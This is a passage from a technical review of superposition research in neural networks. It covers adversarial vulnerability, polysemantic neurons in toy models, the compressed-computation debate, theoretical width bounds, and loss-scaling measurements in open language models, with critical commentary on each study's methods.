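Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated both experiments in more detail. They trained 30 ReLU output models, each with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions, at densities from 1 down to 0.1. They attacked these models with perturbations 10 percent as long as the average input. Their main attack added a little noise to get around the missing gradients, then took one gradient step to increase the total reconstruction error.

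Vulnerability again increased with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for the calculated attacks from 2022. With the gradient attack, however, vulnerability dropped noticeably where the features formed antipodal pairs, so the number of features per dimension does not fully determine vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the drop. One plausible reason is that the two readouts in a pair always move in opposite directions, so the ReLU tends to block one of the two errors.

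Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that changing the sparsity also changes the inputs they use to measure robustness. They argue that this should work against their result, since sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs for an attack to pass through.

To test whether robustness in turn affects superposition, Gorton and Lewis trained new models for 150,000 steps on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models were less vulnerable than ordinary ones and represented fewer features per dimension. In the pair they examined in detail, adversarial training roughly halved the average interference between features. The adversarially trained models were often more robust than their remaining superposition would suggest, although their features formed shapes very similar to those in ordinary models. Gorton and Lewis believe they were the first to show that robustness affects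 superposition, but the 2022 paper had already briefly reported this effect.

These experiments test causation in both directions, but only in networks with known features. Even in those networks, adversarial training both penalises interference and makes the training data denser, because an attack changes many inputs that would otherwise be zero. The phase diagrams predict less superposition for denser data, so density alone could explain some of the reduction in superposition. Training on random perturbations of the same length would show how much of the reduction depends on the perturbations being adversarial.

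### Which features robust training drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examines which features disappear under adversarial training. With network size and training procedure held fixed, the adversarially trained model dropped more features than the ordinary model at each of four sparsities between 0.78 and 0.90. Elimadi chose this range because the effect appears there. At lower sparsities both kinds of model drop most features, and at 0.98 or higher both keep them all.

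He then created two kinds of feature in advance by multiplying 30 features by 6.0, which he called robust, and the other 70 by 0.2, which he called non-robust. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity. The ordinary model dropped no features at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90.

The exact match is less surprising given the sizes of the attack and the features. The attack's size was 10 percent of the average input's length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 for this data, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attack can therefore overwrite any weak feature, so the network gains little by representing it. The strong features' amplitude is also 30 times larger, so errors on them can contribute up to 900 times as much to the loss. This shows that adversarial training drops features that an attack can erase, but not which features of natural images an attack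 can erase.

Elimadi also reports that the surviving features had a total interference near −1 and takes this as evidence of antipodal pairs. However, he adds up signed overlaps, and the total is −1 for any group of unit vectors that sum to zero, including triangles and regular pentagons. Identifying pairs would require the individual overlaps.

Two details of Elimadi's setup matter when comparing these results with earlier ones. His data generator keeps a uniform random value if it exceeds S and otherwise sets it to zero, so at S = 0.9 every active feature lies between 0.9 and 1 before scaling. He also uses a very low threshold for counting a feature as represented: its column must be longer than 0.01. His experiments cover only the effect of robust training on superposition in toy models, and he names real models as the next step.

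### Attacks on a classifier with known classes

Adversarial attacks usually target classification rather than reconstruction error. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) uses a classification task with known features. Each input contains several numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest total. A linear encoder compresses the input into m dimensions, and a linear decoder computes a score for each of n classes, so each class acts as a feature. The correct class can be recalculated after an attack to check whether the model made a mistake or the input's correct class changed.

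If E is the encoder and w_s and w_t are the decoder's directions for the original class and the target class, a perturbation δ changes the difference between their scores by (w_t − w_s) · Eδ. For a fixed length of δ, this is largest when

δ ∝ E^T (w_t − w_s)

In the trained networks, the encoder's directions for a class closely matched its decoder direction. The attack therefore changes the inputs for any third class in proportion to that class's overlap with w_t − w_s. For example, a perturbation that turns class 2 into class 6 may also involve classes 1, 3 and 4 because their directions overlap with w_6 − w_2, even if those classes seem unrelated to the change.

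Attacks found by projected gradient descent, an iterative search, closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions. This agreement mainly confirms that the search works, because the formula is the gradient of the score difference in a linear network and would also hold without superposition.

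The controls are more informative. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack in which the correct class stayed the same. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to remain perpendicular to the others, attacks between the other classes left its inputs alone. They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured accuracy under attack:

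| Hidden dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Within each row, the number of classes rises along with the crowding, and having more classes could by itself make the task harder. Comparing the two rows helps separate these effects. Eight classes in two dimensions give 11.1 percent, while ten classes in five dimensions give 87.2 percent, so the number of classes can't explain most of the drop.

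Interference could also explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Rotating all of a network's hidden directions together leaves the best attack unchanged, so two networks with the same overlaps have the same weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the inputs were correlated, which affected how similar the geometry was between training runs. With independent inputs, 5 percent of attacks transferred between networks. This rose to 33 percent when inputs were correlated in pairs and to 98 percent when correlations across all classes forced nearly the same geometry in every run.

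These experiments measure how changing superposition affects attacks. Stevinson and colleagues leave the reverse, how adversarial training affects feature geometry, to future work. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but do not claim that it is necessary.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They again treated the classes as features, so they didn't have to estimate unknown features. For each successful attack, they calculated how the perturbation changed each class's score and compared this with the pattern predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original and target classes because any successful attack has to change their scores.

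The results below are for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Corrupted images have ordinary damage such as blur or noise, and the attacks changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 of its range.

| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation with predicted pattern | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
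| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The predicted pattern fits well when the layer is narrow and poorly when it is wide. Part of this decline comes from the measure itself. Ten evenly spread directions in ten dimensions have nearly equal overlaps, so the predicted values for the eight remaining classes have little variation to correlate with.

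Accuracy under attack hardly changes with width, whereas accuracy on corrupted images improves. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that vulnerability to attack is not a general result of reduced capacity. But the result is also evidence against overlap in this layer being the main cause. Widening the layer reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, yet the attacks remained about as effective, while the corresponding change had made the toy network immune. Superposition in earlier layers could account for the remaining vulnerability, but this experiment measured only the last layer. The experiment shows that interference affects which other classes an attack disturbs, but it doesn't show that interference makes the attack possible.

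Gorton and Lewis compared real models that differed in robustness to see whether they also differed in superposition. They used versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. They had no direct measure of superposition, so they trained sparse autoencoders on four stages of each network and used the reconstruction error as a substitute. When the autoencoders could use the same number of directions per input, they reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that robust networks have less superposition, and write that they can't think of another explanation.

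Adversarial training may concentrate the activations in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlapped less. Shi and colleagues likewise note that nobody has ruled out confounding factors in this measure. They cite Bereska and colleagues (2025), who estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread over an autoencoder's learned directions. By that measure, adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features, depending on how complex the task was relative to the network's capacity. The two measures don't have to agree, but their disagreement makes it hard to claim that adversarial training generally reduces superposition in real networks.

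Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder directions were active on 100,000 clean and attacked images. In the final stage, the average rose from 126 to 351 under an iterative attack, but only to 128 under a simpler one-step attack. In earlier stages, the increases were at most about 40 percent. Gorton and Lewis later corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated these differences in the original paper. An attack that exploits interference should activate many features, but autoencoders trained on ordinary images may use more directions on any unusual input. Images with random noise of the same size as the attack's changes would be a useful comparison.

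Neither study could reduce superposition throughout a real network and then measure the network's robustness. Gorton and Lewis say they have no method for doing this and therefore can't estimate how much of the vulnerability is due to superposition.

### Other explanations of adversarial examples

Several explanations of adversarial examples do not involve superposition, and Elhage and colleagues called some of them compelling. An early one, from Goodfellow and colleagues (2015), attributes adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. Suppose a classifier computes one weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values in a small colour image. If the weights have an average size of 0.1, changing every pixel value by 2/255 in the most harmful direction shifts the sum by 2.4. Interference cannot cause this shift, because the classifier has only one feature. The shift is large because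 many tiny changes add up, as they also do in an attack on overlapping features.

Another influential explanation, from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), is that classifiers rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the correct class but that a small perturbation can reverse. In their best-known experiment, they trained a classifier on attacked images labelled with the attack's target class. The labels look wrong to a person, but the classifier still learned to classify clean images correctly, so the perturbations must contain patterns that are useful on real data. Gorton and Lewis reply that attacks could contain interfering combinations of useful features, which would also help a new classifier. The two accounts are compatible, as Elimadi's experiment assumes, because a network can store brittle patterns in superposition.

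Other researchers explain vulnerability to adversarial attacks by the geometry of high-dimensional data, the shape of the boundaries between classes, or low-rank weight matrices. Stevinson and colleagues show that superposition adds to the low-rank explanation. Suppose the directions for classes 1 and 2 are perpendicular in a plane. If class 3 lies halfway between them, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the inputs for class 3. If class 3 is instead at 45 degrees to class 1 on the other side, the attack strongly reduces its inputs. Both arrangements have rank two, but the attack differs because it depends on how the directions overlap.

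Gorton and Lewis list six known facts about adversarial examples that superposition could explain, including that the examples transfer between networks and that robust models are less accurate. They suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. The list only weakly supports this, because other theories were designed to explain many of the same facts. Stevinson and colleagues are more cautious and expect the cause to vary between attacks and models. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation, so superposition could be the main cause in networks with little capacity and a minor one elsewhere.

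## Checking how neurons share features when the network must compute

Most of the networks in the experiments so far only had to store features and read them back. The layers of a trained network also compute new features from the ones they receive. Storing a feature takes only a direction, and many overlapping directions fit into m dimensions. Computing a nonlinear function of a feature, such as its absolute value, also takes neurons whose response bends in the right place, and a layer of m ReLU neurons has only m bends. A network could therefore store many more features than it has dimensions and still be unable to compute something new from each of them.

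### A hidden ReLU with nothing to do

To study individual neurons, Elhage and colleagues first added a ReLU to the hidden layer of the copying network:

h = ReLU(W x)

x′ = ReLU(W^T h + b)

With ten features, five neurons and importances of 0.75^i, the best of many runs at each density changed as follows:

| Density | Monosemantic neurons | Features sharing the other neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 5 | none |
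| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 in two neurons |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5 in three neurons |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6 in four neurons |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 8 in five neurons |
| 0.04 and below | 0 | each feature uses a pair of neurons |

The shared neurons often form a kind of binary code. When three features share two neurons, one activates only the first, another activates only the second, and the third activates both. At the lowest densities, every feature has its own pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs.

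This agrees with the prediction that neurons become polysemantic as features become sparser, but the network is a poor test of computation. Copying a feature doesn't require a hidden ReLU, and the trained network bypasses it when possible. If the hidden neurons have biases, training makes them all positive. A neuron whose total input stays above zero behaves linearly, and the output bias can subtract the added constant, which leaves the original ReLU output model. Removing the hidden biases helps only in small networks. With enough features, the network simulates a bias by averaging over many of them, since their values are never negative. Elhage and colleagues used only five neurons partly to avoid this.

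### The absolute-value experiment

Their next network had to output the absolute value of each feature. Active features now take values between −1 and 1, and the input and output weights are separate:

h = ReLU(W_1 x)

y′ = ReLU(W_2 h + b)

No linear map computes an absolute value, so the network has to use the hidden ReLU. Two neurons are enough for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, training produced this solution, apart from some rescaling between input and output weights.

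In the main experiment, the network has 40 neurons for 100 features with importances of 0.8^i, so it could handle only 20 features if they didn't share neurons. At densities of 1 and 0.3, every neuron was monosemantic. A few neurons became slightly polysemantic at 0.1. At 0.03, a small number were highly polysemantic and represented features of low importance, while the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic. More neurons became polysemantic as density fell further, and at 0.001 all of them were.

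Many neurons at intermediate densities had one feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, while its weaker activations would come from a mix of features. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate it most would probably call it monosemantic.

The experiment supports the prediction about neurons in a task where the nonlinearity matters, although Elhage and colleagues judged by eye how polysemantic each neuron was. It is less informative about how well the shared neurons compute. With importances of 0.8^i, the top 20 features account for 98.8 percent of the total importance. A network could compute all 20 without sharing neurons, so the total loss would barely show whether it computes the other 80 accurately. Checking that requires measuring the error for each feature separately.

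### Interference in one direction

Elhage and colleagues examined the weights of one network with limited sharing to see how two features can use the same neuron. Suppose a neuron handles positive values of feature 1 and negative values of feature 2. In the symmetric arrangement, its input weights are [1, −1] and its output weights are [1, 1]. When x_1 = 1 and feature 2 is inactive, the neuron adds 1 to both outputs, so output 2 is wrong by 1. Similarly, output 1 is wrong by 1 when x_2 = −1 and feature 1 is inactive.

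The trained network had instead learned an asymmetric arrangement, with input weights such as [2, −1/2] and output weights such as [1/2, 2]:

- When x_1 = 1 alone, the neuron's activation is 2. It adds the correct value of 1 to output 1 and a false signal of 4 to output 2.
- When x_2 = −1 alone, the activation is 1/2. The neuron adds the correct value of 1 to output 2 and a false signal of only 1/4 to output 1.

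More generally, input weights [r, −1/r] and output weights [1/r, r] give false signals of r² and 1/r². Their product is always 1, so the network can reduce interference with one feature only by increasing it for the other. On its own, this raises the total squared error. When r = 2, the squared errors are 16 and 1/16, compared with 1 and 1 when r = 1.

A second neuron makes it worthwhile by responding to positive values of feature 1 with a strongly negative weight to output 2. If that weight is −5, for example, the false signal at output 2 when x_1 = 1 changes from 4 to 4 − 5 = −1, which the output ReLU turns into the correct value, 0. The negative signal does harm only when feature 2 is also active. Feature 1 still receives the small false signal of 1/4.

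The network contained this arrangement twice. A few other weights didn't fit it, and Elhage and colleagues believe these act as small conditional biases. Since the explanation comes from inspecting weights, one could test it by silencing the second neuron. In the example, output 2 should then jump to 4 when only feature 1 is active, while output 1 should stay correct.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

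Features share neurons in this way because there are too few neurons, but neurons can also become polysemantic when there are enough for every feature. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity. Random starting weights happen to assign two features to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap. The causes identified in the paper include regularisation, which penalises large weights or activations, and noise in the neurons.

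The effect is easiest to follow in a copying network with a penalty on the sum of the absolute hidden activations. The penalty shrinks all of a feature's weights by the same amount, whereas the reconstruction error makes them grow in proportion to their size. The largest weight therefore tends to outgrow the others, and each feature ends up on a single neuron, usually the one where it started out strongest. If two features share a neuron with the same sign, they interfere, and training removes one of them from that neuron. If they have opposite signs, they form an antipodal pair and both stay, because the output ReLU removes the negative signal.

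Two given features start out strongest on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and half of these collisions have opposite signs. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of lasting collisions is

n(n − 1) / (4m)

With 256 features, the estimate is about 64 for 256 neurons and still about 4 for 4,096 neurons. Experiments over this range roughly matched it.

These networks have at least as many dimensions as features, so they have polysemantic neurons without superposition, as in the earlier example of two rotated features.

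The inputs behind this estimate never had two active features, so an antipodal pair never caused an error. If features were sometimes active together, the errors would push training to separate them, and far fewer collisions might last. The absolute-value network also has no penalty on its activations and is short of neurons, but its results don't show that the shortage causes all the sharing at a density of 0.001. Repeating the experiment with 200 neurons, enough for two per feature, would test this, because a shortage couldn't explain any neurons that remained polysemantic.

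### The compressed-computation dispute

A network that computes more functions than it has neurons would be stronger evidence than polysemantic neurons alone. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, seemed to have trained one. They wanted a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into components, and gave a network with 50 ReLU neurons the task of computing, for each of 100 sparse features,

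y_i = x_i + ReLU(x_i)

A fixed random matrix places the features along nearly perpendicular directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual connection carries this vector past the neurons unchanged, and the transpose of the matrix reads out the result. The residual connection already supplies x_i, so the neurons seem to need to compute only the 100 ReLU functions.

The naive solution gives each of 50 features its own neuron and ignores the other 50. The squared error on an ignored feature is ReLU(x)², which averages 1/6 when x is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Since half the features are ignored, the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, per active feature. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all the features similarly.

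Braun and colleagues chose the name "compressed computation" because they weren't sure their network was computing in superposition. Superposition should depend on sparse inputs, and they suspected their network's solution depended on sparsity less than expected. They couldn't settle this and left it for later work.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low loss to an accident in the training target. Stefan Heimersheim was an author of both papers. The random directions are only nearly perpendicular, with typical overlaps of about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The residual connection therefore delivers x_i plus a little of every other feature, and the neurons have to correct this as well. What they actually have to produce is

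ReLU(x) + M x

where M, the mixing matrix, has zeros on its diagonal and the overlaps with their signs reversed everywhere else.

Bhagat and colleagues then trained a plain network directly on this target, which let them choose M. Setting M to a random matrix reproduced the general pattern of the original results. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution. Its advantage grew as the entries in M increased in size to about 0.03, then shrank.

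To test whether mixing had helped only by steering training towards a good solution that would also work without it, they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training with M set to zero. The loss immediately rose to the level of the naive solution or above it.

Shi and colleagues note that these curves come from single runs, without error bars. The mechanism is also not fully understood, since a network built by hand from M reproduced the general pattern but did not perform as well as the trained network.

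A short calculation supports the reanalysis, at least for inputs with a single active feature. Setting each feature to 1 in turn gives 100 output vectors, which form a 100-by-100 matrix. This matrix has rank at most 50 because the outputs are linear combinations of 50 neuron activations. Without mixing, the correct matrix is the identity, and any matrix of rank at most 50 differs from it by a total squared error of at least 50. The naive solution has an error of exactly 50, so sharing cannot improve on it for these inputs. With mixing, the correct matrix is the identity plus M, which stretches some directions more than others. A matrix of rank 50 can come closer to this one by keeping the directions it stretches most. The reanalysis also found that the neurons' directions were concentrated in the subspace of the 50 largest eigenvalues of M, which fits this calculation.

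The calculation applies to networks whose output is a linear function of the hidden neurons. The absolute-value network has another ReLU at the output, which can remove negative false signals, so the calculation doesn't affect the evidence that its neurons share features. This difference probably also explains why sharing lowers squared error in one network and not the other.

### A clean target with a different loss

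In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection so that the target was exactly ReLU(x). They kept 100 features and 50 neurons and set the density to 0.02. Under squared error, the network again computed half the features and dropped the others.

They then trained it on the fourth power of the error. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same total square, but the fourth powers total 1 for the single error and only 0.01 for the hundred small ones. The new loss therefore penalises a few large errors much more than many small ones, and the network learned all 100 features about equally well.

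To measure how evenly the errors were spread, they divided the standard deviation of the features' errors by the mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the rest have equal errors. It was 0.999 under squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for every exponent they tried from 2.5 to 8. It hardly varied across ten random seeds.

In the trained network, each feature activated a set of five to seven neurons, called its codeword. Each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. Since two codewords share few neurons, a linear readout can largely distinguish the features. The trained readout was almost exactly a scaled version of the input weights' pseudoinverse, the best linear approximation to an inverse.

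Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this account by taking the activations that one feature produced and placing them on another feature's codeword neurons. In every pair with codewords of equal length, the largest output then belonged to the second feature. They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one input weight for neurons in a codeword, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the readout. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 28 times for the naive solution. Codes they designed themselves worked about as well if they first reduced the overlaps between codewords, so the particular codewords that training found don't seem to be special.

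The variation in the large input weights remains partly unexplained. Neurons in more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. But the weights vary almost as much in a designed code where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords.

The factor of 28 is based on the fourth-power loss, which penalizes dropped features very heavily. By the rank calculation, this network can't have a lower total squared error than the naive solution on inputs with one active feature. It returns only about 81 percent of each active feature's correct value, and it adds small false signals to the other outputs. The published comparison of squared errors includes only inputs on which the feature in question is positive, so it leaves out the false signals in the outputs of inactive features. The network computes rough versions of 100 functions with 50 neurons,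 but whether this is better than computing 50 of them perfectly depends on how much large errors matter.

### How much width computing requires

These experiments involve at most a few functions per neuron. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied how the required width grows with the number of functions. Their main example is a network that receives sparse true-or-false features and must compute n new ones, each of which is true when two particular inputs are both true. Merely storing n such features can take as few as log n neurons, up to a constant factor. Computing them takes at least on the order of

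√(n log n)

neurons. For a million features, log₂ n is about 20, while √(n log₂ n) is about 4,500. Conversely, m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features.

The bound comes from counting the possible lists of n pairs, all of which a single architecture has to handle by changing only its weights. Specifying one list takes on the order of n log n bits. A layer with m neurons has about m² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m² must be at least of that order. The same bound applies to a network that only has to rearrange its features in any requested order. The extra width is therefore needed for one architecture to be able to carry out any task in a large family, and the bound doesn't directly limit a single fixed task such as taking absolute values.

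Adler and Shavit also give an error-free construction that needs on the order of √n log n neurons, which is close to the minimum. It assumes that only a fixed number of inputs are active at once. Their bound and construction both concern networks whose inputs and outputs are also in superposition. The absolute-value and compressed-computation networks have an easier task, because they effectively receive every feature separately and are short only of neurons.

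A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on logical tasks. They used the signs of the weights to identify overlapping groups of neurons that act as channels for particular features. Adler and Shavit regard this arrangement as one of the techniques in their construction.

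The codewords found under the fourth-power loss resemble a different construction in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), which uses random sparse codes to compute the AND of every pair of features. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies a toy model of the same all-pairs problem, describes dense circuits, unlike the sparse theoretical constructions. It also criticises toy models from 2022 because the computation in them is largely trivial.

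The resemblances are in the pattern of the weights and don't extend to capacity. In Adler and Shavit's construction, the number of functions per neuron grows with the width of the layer, while the network trained on the fourth-power loss computes two functions per neuron at a single width. A larger version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, again two per neuron, was also trained. Its errors were still spread fairly evenly, but it wasn't checked for the same kind of code.

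Finding a computed feature in a layer doesn't show that training produced it. Shi and colleagues report that Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable random one-layer networks make the AND of every pair of features readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√m. A linear readout could therefore find thousands of such features in a network that was never trained to compute them.

### Controls for a claim of computation in superposition

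A claim that a trained network computes in superposition needs several controls, most of which are cheap in a network with known features:

- Write out everything the neurons have to produce, including corrections to any path that bypasses them, and retrain with the unintended parts removed.
- Compare the network with the best solution that doesn't share neurons. That solution should be allowed to output a constant for each feature it drops, and both should be scored on the same loss.
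- Report the error for each feature separately, and include inputs on which the feature is inactive.
- Evaluate one trained network at several densities. If it relies on sparse inputs, its errors should grow faster than the number of active features.
- Train a version with enough neurons for every function, using several random seeds, to see how much sharing remains without a shortage.
- Apply the same readout to a random network, to find out which functions are readable without training.
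- Change the activations of the shared neurons and check that the outputs change as the proposed mechanism predicts.

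## Testing the predictions in language models, where features are unknown

Most of these controls start from a list of the functions that a network has to compute, but researchers don't have such a list for a language model. They have to estimate the directions, densities and importances of its features, so a mismatch with the toy model may come from the theory or from the estimates.

Errors in one estimate carry over to the others. Researchers usually take the directions from a sparse autoencoder and count how often each one is active. Suppose a feature is active on 1 percent of inputs, and the autoencoder splits it into two nearly identical directions that are each active on half of those inputs. Researchers would then measure two features, each half as common as the real one, with a large positive overlap that the toy model predicts networks will avoid. Errors can also produce false agreement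 with the toy model. Most sparse autoencoders only allow non-negative activations, so a single property with positive and negative values may be split into two opposite directions, which look like an antipodal pair.

Importance is even harder to estimate, because a language model's training loss only measures how well the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and assigns no weights to features. A researcher can remove a direction from the activations and see how much the predictions worsen. But this also removes 9 percent of the squared length of any other feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the removed one, so superposition distorts the measurement. Elhage and colleagues suggested training models of different sizes, or with different regularisation, and inferring the importance and sparsity of real features from the losses and from how sparsely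 the neurons are active. That inference needs a theory of how importance and sparsity affect the loss, and if that theory is the toy model, the same measurements can't also test it.

Different sets of directions can account for the same activations, so accurate reconstruction doesn't show which directions are right. Shi and colleagues review mathematical results on when a sparse autoencoder recovers the true features. One variant is guaranteed to recover them, but only under an assumed model of how the activations arise. According to another analysis, the best solution recovers the true features only under strict sparsity conditions. Finding a direction with a recognisable meaning doesn't show that a language model's activations satisfy either set of assumptions.

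### The comparisons from 2022

Elhage and colleagues argued that their toy models were realistic because they agreed with what people had already seen in real networks, where the same layer often contains both polysemantic and monosemantic neurons. In the image classifier InceptionV1, a larger fraction of neurons is polysemantic in later layers. In language models, neurons in the first MLP layer (the first layer with an activation function applied to each neuron) are often extremely polysemantic.

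They also compared individual neurons. Earlier work on language models had found neurons that seem interpretable from their strongest activations but respond more weakly to other things, much like the neurons with one main feature in the absolute-value network.

These comparisons do little to distinguish superposition from other explanations. Neurons can also respond to several features because of incidental polysemanticity, or because the features are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with individual neurons. The observations were also known before the toy models existed, so matching them is a weaker test than a new prediction would be.

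The trends across layers depend on guesses about sparsity, though they look more specific. Elhage and colleagues suggest that later layers of an image model represent higher-level features, which occur less often, as a floppy ear is rarer than an edge. For language models, they suggest that the first MLP layer may distinguish between meanings of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German, and that such features would be very sparse. They did not measure how often either kind of feature occurs. Someone using the toy model can therefore explain polysemanticity in both the late layers of an image model and the first MLP layer of a language model by assuming that the features in both are rare.

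The trend in InceptionV1 could also arise simply because people find it harder to recognise what a late neuron's inputs have in common, and so call more late neurons polysemantic. A better test would be to estimate the frequencies of a set of features independently, use them to predict which layers should have more polysemantic neurons, and only then examine the neurons.

### How loss should fall with width

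A quantitative prediction is harder to satisfy by accident than a qualitative one. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used a version of the toy model to predict how a language model's loss falls as its width m grows.

The prediction starts from the typical overlap between two directions. Let u be a fixed unit vector in m dimensions and v a unit vector in a random direction. If we rotate the coordinates so that u lies along the first axis, the overlap u · v is the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's m coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so the squared overlap averages 1/m and a typical overlap is about 1/√m.

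Arranging the directions carefully hardly improves this average. Dividing the lower bound on the total squared overlap, n(n − m)/m, by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives an average of at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m.

Suppose that one feature is active with a value near 1. The other features' readouts receive false signals of around 1/√m, where m is the width. Negative biases of about that size can remove most of these signals but also lower the active feature's own readout by a similar amount, so its squared error is proportional to 1/m. Doubling the width should therefore halve this part of the loss, regardless of how common the individual features are.

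If a network without superposition represents the most common features perfectly and drops the rest, its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1. With one feature per dimension, the loss of a network of width m then falls as 1/m^(α−1). The exponent depends entirely on the data. At α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13 percent.

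To compare these cases on the same data, Liu and colleagues controlled superposition through the optimiser. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the columns of W, which led the networks to drop rare features. They also used a negative version that pushes every column's length towards 1, so that the network represents all features. Their larger toy models had 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, with three different frequency distributions:

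| How frequency declines with rank | Exponent of loss against width when all features are represented |
|---|---|
| Exponentially | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| As a power law, α = 1.2 | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| Linearly | 0.89 ± 0.05 |

With ordinary weight decay, only the power-law frequencies gave a loss that followed a power law. In smaller models with 1,000 features, raising the average number of active features from 1 to about 7.5 increased the loss roughly in proportion but left the exponent unchanged.

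The 1/m rule broke down when a few features were far more common than the rest. The exponent stayed near 1 until α reached about 1.5, then rose to roughly 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues explain the rise by noting that only about m²/2 directions can all have small overlaps with one another. If the network squeezes the remaining, rarer features together and reconstructs them poorly, the loss is proportional to their total frequency, which falls as 1/m^(2(α−1)). Liu and colleagues observed the switch between the two exponents but could not derive it.

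The toy model alone does not predict that a network will represent every feature. Guo and colleagues found that networks below a critical width drop some of their features. Liu and colleagues made their networks represent every feature by using negative weight decay, which pushes vectors towards unit length. Language models have no such pressure, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study why language models would do so without it. They suggest that the loss function used for predicting tokens may be responsible.

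### The measurements in open language models

For language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. A token's direction is its row in the language model head, the matrix that turns the final hidden vector into a score for every possible next token. This choice avoids sparse autoencoders. The number of features, their directions and their frequencies are all known. There are typically more than 50,000 features, in a space of a few thousand dimensions at most.

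"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. No token's row in the output matrix had a length near zero, so the paper concluded that the models represent every token and are in strong superposition. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent α close to 1, for which the toy model predicts a loss exponent of 1. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, although the data were noisy and the paper did not fit a line to them.

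They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

L = C / m^a + constant

with the same C and a for all models, and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The fit, which had 18 parameters in total, gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, they combined two published relationships. Loss falls with the number of parameters to the power 0.35, and the number of parameters grows with width to the power 2.52. Multiplying the two gives a = 0.88 ± 0.06. Both estimates are close to 1, though each is about two of its stated uncertainties below it.

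### Other routes to the same exponent

Some of these measurements would give much the same result without the proposed mechanism. Random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so the head of an untrained model with random rows would also follow the predicted line. Bunched rows would have raised the average, so the measurement could have detected them, but it can't show that training arranged the rows to limit interference.

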